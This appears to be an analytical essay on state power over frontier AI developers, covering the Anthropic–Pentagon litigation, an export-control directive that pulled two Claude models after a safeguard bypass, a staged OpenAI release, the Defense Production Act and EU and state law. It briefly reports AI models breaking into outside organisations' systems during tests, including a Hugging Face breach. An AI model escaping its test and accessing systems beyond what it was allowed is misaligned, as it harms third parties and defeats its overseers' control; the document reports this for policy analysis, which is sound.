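Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its active judges sitting. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is hard to reconcile with an interpretation of the law that could cover every developer of AI models.

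The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. These cases show that its judges are willing to overrule a panel on this kind of question, but they are weak evidence of the odds without a count of the requests the court turned down. In California, the government had appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The November filings do not suggest that a settlement was close.

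### The case for the Pentagon

The courts had to decide whether particular statutes and constitutional rules allowed the government's actions. Whether a supplier should be able to limit military use at all is a separate matter, and the Pentagon's argument has four steps:

1. Elected leaders, and the officials who answer to them, should decide how the military fights.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
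3. Commanders need tools that work when they are needed, without a refusal from the software or a dispute with its maker.
4. The Pentagon should therefore insist on all lawful uses and keep out any supplier that will not agree.

Hegseth compared Anthropic with Boeing, which sells aircraft to the Pentagon but has no say in the missions they fly.

Anthropic accepts the first step. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The dispute starts at the second step. A company that declines to sell something does not stop the customer from buying it elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. But his complaint about a veto had some force in February, when Claude had no rival on the classified networks. It had much less by May, after the Pentagon reached agreements with eight other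 companies.

The Boeing comparison fits the chain of command well but reliability less well. Aircraft makers tell their customers what speeds and loads an aircraft can safely take. Amodei's view that Claude was not fit to control lethal weapons resembles such a warning, and a sensible air force would listen to it. But an air force could exceed the limit in an emergency and accept the risk, whereas Anthropic wanted a prohibition. The surveillance clause resembles an engineering limit even less, because Anthropic worried that the law would permit surveillance the company thought wrong, as well as that Claude might collect too much.

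The third step is the strongest part of the Pentagon's argument, especially because of a disputed meeting in December 2025. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a prohibition. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any operational role beyond its usage policy, and an offer to make exceptions is more flexible than a flat ban. Even so, if Michael's account is right, a commander with little time might have had to wait for a company executive to answer a call, and it is easy to see why the Pentagon found that intolerable.

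On the fourth step, the two sides agree that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendor. Lin called it "undisputedly free" to do so, and Amodei had offered to help it stop using Anthropic. They still dispute whether the Pentagon may also keep Anthropic out of other contractors' work and label the company a security risk. The government argues that if it only cancelled Anthropic's contract, Claude would remain inside products bought from others. This is a real problem, since models often reach the military through contractors. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already appear to deal with risky subcontractors and that Michael's assessment had never mentioned the concern.

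### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's argument also starts from a principle that most people accept:

1. A private company may choose what it sells and for which purposes.
2. A developer has unusual knowledge of where its model fails.
3. The law has not caught up with what AI makes possible, so a use can be lawful and still be dangerous or wrong.
4. Until the law catches up, a developer may reasonably keep a few narrow exclusions in its contracts.

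The Pentagon can accept the first step and still refuse to buy. It objects to the second because knowing how a model fails doesn't qualify a company to judge military necessity. A developer can describe the failures and leave the decision to the customer. Anthropic already permitted weapons development and offensive cyber operations, so its two exclusions reflected a moral and political judgement as well as a technical one.

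The third step matters most. An intelligence agency could lawfully hold many separate records about a person that no analyst would have time to combine. A model could combine them for millions of people with little effort, and rules written for human analysts may have relied on analysts' limited time without mentioning it. "Any lawful use" also gives the executive much discretion, because it interprets the law first and often in secret. A court may correct that interpretation only years later, if anyone learns enough to sue.

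The Pentagon replies that Congress should fix bad law. Nobody elected Amodei, and he could change Anthropic's terms at any time. His exclusions also bind only Anthropic, so an agency that wanted to carry out mass surveillance could use another company's model. All this is true, so usage terms are a poor long-term protection for civil liberties. But it doesn't follow that a company must supply the means for surveillance until Congress acts. If Congress is the right body to decide, a public refusal may even help by drawing legislators' attention to the issue.

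Some people with military experience took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists supporting briefs from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the Pentagon. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reported that in November a Trump-aligned think tank used Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier AI against it. The warnings slightly strengthen the Pentagon's case, since a company that makes something so powerful can hardly expect the state to let it set the terms of use.

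On balance, the Pentagon has the better argument about who should command military operations, and Anthropic about whether a supplier may decline to take part. The Pentagon could have respected both principles without the sanctions of February and March, by buying other models and telling its contractors not to use Claude in particular systems, with reasons specific to each system.

### What the Pentagon obtained

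Before the ultimatum, Anthropic had already agreed to give up most of its restrictions after the Pentagon demanded that it allow all lawful uses. It would probably have kept them otherwise, so this was influence in the sense used here, and the Pentagon achieved it through ordinary bargaining. The Pentagon may have gained little in practice, because the two sides never signed the new contract.

The threats and sanctions produced no further concessions on the two exclusions, which Anthropic kept after the deadline, the designations and the loss in September. In its October petition, Anthropic still described mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare as the only restrictions it had refused to drop.

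The courts' limits on the sanctions help explain Anthropic's resistance. The company told Lin that the full set could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. But the injunction removed the broadest measures within a month, leaving the loss of Pentagon work, which the company could afford.

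The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic also weakened the threat, because carrying it out in full would have hurt the state too, as in the last version of the invented army contract. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months after calling it a security risk, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Press reports in April, cited in Lin's ruling, said that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

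Removing Claude also took longer than planned. The 180 days set on 5 March would have ended on 1 September, but Mondaq gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related activities. Contractors must check whether anything they deliver to the Pentagon contains Claude or is produced with it. They may keep using Claude in unrelated business, and they have to remove it only after a contracting officer instructs them in writing.

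The Pentagon got models without Anthropic's exclusions because other developers accepted its terms. The sanctions did little to bring this about. OpenAI announced its deal on the day of the ban, before any formal designation, and Hegseth had already said that other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns. The other vendors' quick agreement suggests that this was true, although he may have been exaggerating to put pressure on Amodei.

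The larger effect may be on developers that have not yet refused anything. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. If the September decision stands, a supplier negotiating with the Pentagon will know that safeguards trained into its model can be grounds for exclusion, and it may remove them before anyone asks.

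## Orders and requests that stop a release

By the summer of 2026, the courts had largely confined the sanctions on Anthropic to Pentagon work. The Commerce Department then took two of the company's models off the market worldwide with a single letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a new model at the request of White House offices.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, which is quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic would need a licence before it gave any foreign national, including its own employees,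 access to either model anywhere in the world. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

The letter was an export-control directive, an order restricting the transfer of a technology to foreign persons, whether in the United States or abroad. Lawyers call it an "is informed" letter, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately informs one company that it now needs a licence. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

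Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since a total shutdown puts more pressure on officials than a partial one, but the threat of penalties for every wrongly admitted user explains the decision well enough.

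### When using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two laws but did not explain how they applied. His order seems to depend on four steps:

1. An AI model is a technology covered by export law.
2. Anyone who sends the model a question and receives an answer has obtained a "release" of that technology.
3. A release to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.
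4. The Commerce Department may require a licence if the technology could reach a foreign military's intelligence service.

The deemed-export rule, which covers foreign nationals in the United States, is well established. If an American firm shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Chinese engineer in California, the law treats the firm as having sent the designs to China. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

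The claim that using a model amounts to a release is much weaker, because a user never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS statement that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

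The Commerce Department could respond in two ways. First, it could argue that foreign companies can train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation), so access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The second argument comes from Rozenshtein. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an output that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself qualify. But this would cover only dangerous outputs. To justify banning all foreign use, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters let too many of them through.

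The provision on military intelligence is also an odd basis for a worldwide order, because it concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, and Lutnick's order covered Canadians and Britons as well. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. Lutnick's other authority, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked him whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process the act requires. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions about the order.

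Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay calls it novel and uncertain. Both say export law fits the model weights best. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have affected only the company's foreign staff, possibly including researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The legal basis was therefore weakest for ordinary customers, whose access the government most wanted to restrict.

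### The disputed security reason

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former senior White House adviser on AI, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He describes the flaw as grave and the export controls as a last resort. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

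Anthropic considered the flaw minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later ran tests and found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but others can check it because the company named the models.

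Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. According to S&P Global (2026), he named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a recall. Because CAISI had largely stopped publishing its research, outsiders cannot check what it told Lutnick.

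Some critics suspected that the order was a further attempt to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But two weeks later officials also restrained OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration. This makes it less likely that punishment was the main motive, though it does not explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request.

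### The terms on which the models returned

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

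By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the filter stops a request, an older model answers instead. The company also made four commitments:

- It will give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand.
- It will quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and significant misuse.
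- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a common, voluntary standard.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so the new filter is better evidence of influence. On 12 June the company said many users already found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, but within three weeks it broadened them. It admits that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained of blocked questions about basic biology. If Anthropic is right about the original flaw, its customers had more harmless requests blocked for a fairly small gain in security.

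The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said at the time that it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners could have the model. On 9 July, Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow set of American organisations, according to Quartz (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

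### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before the Anthropic directive. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved customers. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman to make sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the request was made because of GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability.

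The preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 customers. OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this process as customer-by-customer approval. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman later said that federal reviewers had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, but neither side has published a list of them. OpenAI announced a general release on 7 July and released the model on 9 July.

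Part of this might have happened without the government's involvement. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, and the company planned two more weeks of testing by human experts. But OpenAI said that the government's process kept good tools from people who needed them and should not become the long-term default, so it probably would not have chosen that process itself. The government therefore probably influenced who got the model first, and perhaps delayed the release by some days.

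### An order and a request compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | A licence requirement, backed by penalties | A request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access | Nobody at first, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved customers |
| Time until general access | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |
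| Known change to the product | A stricter filter | None published |
| Legal challenge | A customer's lawsuit | No formal decision to challenge |

The request achieved much of what the order did, with less disruption. OpenAI could keep working with some customers and prepare for the launch, and officials did not have to defend a new reading of export law. The White House also did not have to accept responsibility. When the press reported that the White House had approved the launch, an official told Axios' *Scoop* that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies decide when to release their models.

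Kessler's testimony gives reason to doubt this. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June executive order, which describes its review as voluntary. Companies have seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, so they will take even a polite request seriously.

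The threat probably wasn't OpenAI's only reason to agree. OpenAI had begun cooperating before the Anthropic directive, and Altman said that a company offering powerful models widely needs to be confident in its safety claims. OpenAI was also discussing a possible government shareholding at the time. In Dahl's terms, the chance that it would agree was well above zero without the threat, so the threat can explain only part of its compliance.

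A request also gives courts and legislators less to examine than an order does. Anthropic's customers could at least read the directive once the press published it, and one of them sued. OpenAI's customers had no published criteria and no way to appeal if officials left them off the list.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Officials used export law to stop a model. The Defense Production Act of 1950 mostly serves the opposite purpose, to make companies produce what national defence requires. It gives the government three main powers:

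- It can put its own orders ahead of a company's other work. The same part of the Act lets it require companies to accept contracts and allocate scarce goods, as it did with aluminium and copper during the Korean War.
- It can finance production through purchases, loans and loan guarantees.
- It can gather information from companies. President Biden used this power to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, a requirement that the Trump administration later rescinded.

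A priority order would let the Pentagon get access to a model that a developer already sells ahead of other customers. Officials use this power regularly, including for software. It is much less clear whether they could make a developer supply a model on terms it has rejected, or build a new one. The power to force a company to accept contracts is largely untested, as is the power to allocate goods, which governments have hardly used since the Korean War.

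The question became urgent on 24 February 2026, when Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to obtain Claude without its two remaining restrictions. Anthropic's account of that meeting is undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends largely on what Hegseth would have demanded.

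If Hegseth had demanded the existing model without the contractual restrictions, the government could have argued that it was only changing the terms of sale, because the weights and abilities would be the same. The Act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Anthropic could have answered that the restrictions are part of its service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. By default, the regulations let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

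Such an order would have required little technical work, because the two restrictions existed only in the contract. To remove refusals trained into the weights, however, the company would have to make a changed model. The government could argue that the Defense Production Act covers this work, because it defines services to include developing a critical technology. But when the FBI made a similar demand in 2015 and 2016, that Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on a vaguer law than the Act, so the precedent is not decisive. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, if courts regard a developer's choices about its model as speech.

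Even if a government won in court, it might not get a good model. A judge can more easily check whether a company has delivered an existing file than whether reluctant engineers have done their best work on a new model. A legal power to compel does not remove this problem of effort, which Hart and colleagues describe.

According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February, when it turned to the supply-chain designation instead. In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that Trump had not invoked the Act over AI. Rozenshtein notes that such a threat can work without a court victory if it is credible enough to change a company's behaviour, but Anthropic did not give in to this one. The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Cecire's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) discusses an expiry due that year,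 and when Hegseth made his threat, the latest extension ran only to September 2026.

### Whether this amounts to control

The speed of compliance is the best evidence that the state has effective control. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but obeyed it the same evening, and OpenAI accepted the staged release despite disliking it. The Pentagon, which could take away only business connected with the government, had tried for months to change two clauses in a contract and failed. Lutnick, by contrast, threatened penalties over sales to customers everywhere, which Anthropic could not ignore.

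Stopping a release is simpler than improving a model. The letter of 12 June did not specify what Anthropic should repair, and the company and the government worked together for more than two weeks to produce the new filter. The shutdown strengthened the government's bargaining position, but officials still needed Anthropic's staff and knowledge to build a better safeguard. They also had little expertise of their own. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by Axios, says CAISI needs $84 million a year for the tasks in Trump's AI action plan, several times its actual budget.

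The shutdown also hurt the state. According to Steptoe, another law firm, security experts led by Alex Stamos wrote that it had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Officials therefore had their own reasons to settle quickly, so a developer in a later dispute might decide to wait.

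The shutdown was also worldwide because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, a limitation officials may not be able to count on again. Greenberg Traurig already advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and to review their access. A developer with reliable checks could obey the same order and keep selling to Americans. That might satisfy a government worried about foreign spies, but it would do nothing about domestic criminals. An order of this kind is weaker still against models with published weights. The order also did not stop a company's American staff from using models for internal research, although internal tests at OpenAI led to the Hugging Face breach a month after the order.

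Nobody knows how much of the directive a court would uphold. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it set aside, according to The Next Web (2026). Because Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, a judge may find that there is nothing left to decide. The government could then still use the threat of a similar directive to influence developers, without a court having ruled on whether this one was legal.

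Critics object to the process as much as to the result. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complains that it has no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Without published criteria, officials could favour one developer and outsiders could not prove it. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law. A source told Axios that the directive might have been avoidable if industry and government had agreed beforehand on how to judge the severity of such flaws. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria: how much a flaw adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it,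 and how easily others could find it.

The government answers that it could not wait. Fable 5 was already on sale, so if the flaw was as serious as Sacks says, attackers could have used it while officials consulted the public on a rule. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration that the models' reach into federal and financial systems was worrying. These are good reasons for a power to act within hours. But they don't explain why Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger, when the company needed them to repair the model quickly. Urgency also became a weaker justification the longer the controls remained in place.

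Some legislators want to put such a power into law. In July, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports.

The closest later use of export controls concerned computing power. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting advanced chips in data centres outside China, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. This time the department published a general rule, and it followed with guidance on 1 December. Some operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

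The November rule can prevent a model from being trained, because a developer without enough chips cannot complete a large training run. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, who said that losing all its overseas computing might lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, was already behind schedule with a model due in November, and one source expected the restrictions to delay it into 2027. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported this, so it can hardly have caused the whole delay. Zhipu has also been working with Huawei on Chinese-made chips, which the United States cannot withhold.

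## Binding laws and voluntary commitments

The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to take Fable 5 off the market. The European Union has a law written for such cases, the AI Act, which lets officials demand information about a general-purpose model, examine it, keep it off the European market and fine its developer. In the United States, a few states have passed narrower laws, while the federal government has relied mainly on a voluntary accord with six companies.

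### What a statute adds to a promise

An agreement binds only the companies that sign it. Meta has no testing agreement with CAISI, and in July 2025 it declined to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It still had to obey the Act to offer its models in Europe.

A company can also abandon its own promises, as OpenAI and Google did with their limits on military use, but it cannot repeal a statute. A legislature can weaken a statute, but it usually does so in public, and a company that ignores the law in the meantime risks a penalty. Published criteria let developers work out beforehand whether a rule applies to them, which smaller companies cannot do with the White House's secret review framework.

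A statute cannot list every danger, but it can impose a general duty that covers unlisted ones. In the hypothetical case of the model that could locate photographs, a duty to reduce serious risks would let a regulator decide that the new ability was a serious risk. The developer would then have to comply or go to court.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have extra time to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Every developer must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*,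 2026).

Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these extra duties. The White House review, by contrast, appears to leave out open-weight models.

The Commission can start by demanding documents. If these don't show whether a developer complies, its AI Office may evaluate the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientific experts.

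The European Commission can demand much more access than private evaluators have obtained by agreement. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include access to the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. By comparison, OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo Research, a private evaluator.

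The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they had contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. This would count against Accenture, which has commercial ties to Anthropic. It could also rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, because they gained their experience by working with developers.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation raises serious concern. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It can also make a developer's voluntary commitment to reduce a systemic risk legally binding.

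The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it has urgent grounds, such as a risk of serious damage to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This power is the closest European equivalent to the letter that stopped Fable 5, although that letter did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law. Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

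The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure therefore matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, the maximum would be:

0.03 × $47 billion = $1.41 billion

At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026, the maximum fine would be about eleven days' revenue, or seven times the ceiling of the company's former Pentagon agreement. But the fine is based on turnover in the preceding year, which may be much lower than the current rate for a fast-growing company. It must also be proportionate, so few companies are likely to pay the maximum.

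### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

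The second set is a fairly clean test of influence, because those companies had failed to meet a public duty for up to a year. If they publish their summaries now, the law will probably be the reason. Leading developers' answers about safety will be harder to interpret, because several had already published their own safety policies. According to Arab48, the requests also went to Chinese companies, whereas CAISI's known agreements are with American ones.

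In October the AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people as saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

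The Act may not cover these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* conceded that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

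The Commission's argument is stronger for models that were already on sale, because the exclusion covers only work done before a model's release. The Commission can also point out that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can answer that they never meant to test in the real world, and that an accident in a laboratory test does not put a model on the market. If the companies win, the Act will have much the same gap as the White House's 30-day review, which does not cover the months of internal use before a launch.

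### The exclusion of military uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision and its official explanations, a system sold to both armies and police forces must comply with the Act, but an army may still use it for defence without following the Act's rules. If an army adopts a product made for civilians, its military use is also exempt.

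The EU AI Act's military exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, and does not mention the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that sells a model to European businesses therefore still has to document and test it, even if an army also uses it. A version made only for a military, like Claude Gov, would probably fall outside most of the rules.

The EU made the exclusion because its treaties leave national security to the member states, and because the Act's drafters considered international law a better framework for the use of lethal force. With this exclusion, the Act would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A European government that wanted a model for autonomous weapons would still be limited mainly by its own law, international law and whatever usage terms the developer could negotiate.

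The boundary is also hard to draw. The Act covers police work but not national security, yet a police force and an intelligence agency might use the same system to look for the same terrorist suspect. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law and that a future court ruling could narrow it. Until then, a government has an incentive to describe a borderline use as national security.

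### State laws in the United States

California and New York have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. Both rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million |
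| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer that earns $47 billion a year earns $1 million in about eleven minutes. More importantly, a company has to keep its own published promises. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that departs from its safety framework, and a developer that changes the framework significantly must publish the new version with its reasons.

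The weakness of this approach is that each company writes its own framework. A vague one is easy to follow, so the law may reward developers that promise little. California does, however, cover internal use of models, which the EU may not. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from such use. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not clearly protect staff who talk to private evaluators such as METR.

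### Federal law and the fight over state rules

Some members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from making such laws. They argue that up to fifty different sets of rules would burden American developers and help China. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

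The strongest argument for a single federal law is that frontier models are sold nationwide and their dangers cross state borders. That argument is stronger when Congress replaces the state rules it removes. The ban proposed in 2025 would have overridden state laws without imposing federal safety duties on developers.

The administration has so far preferred cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Narrower proposals, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, are before Congress, but in the companies' agreement with the White House, general federal rules were still only a possibility for later.

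### Older law and the Federal Trade Commission

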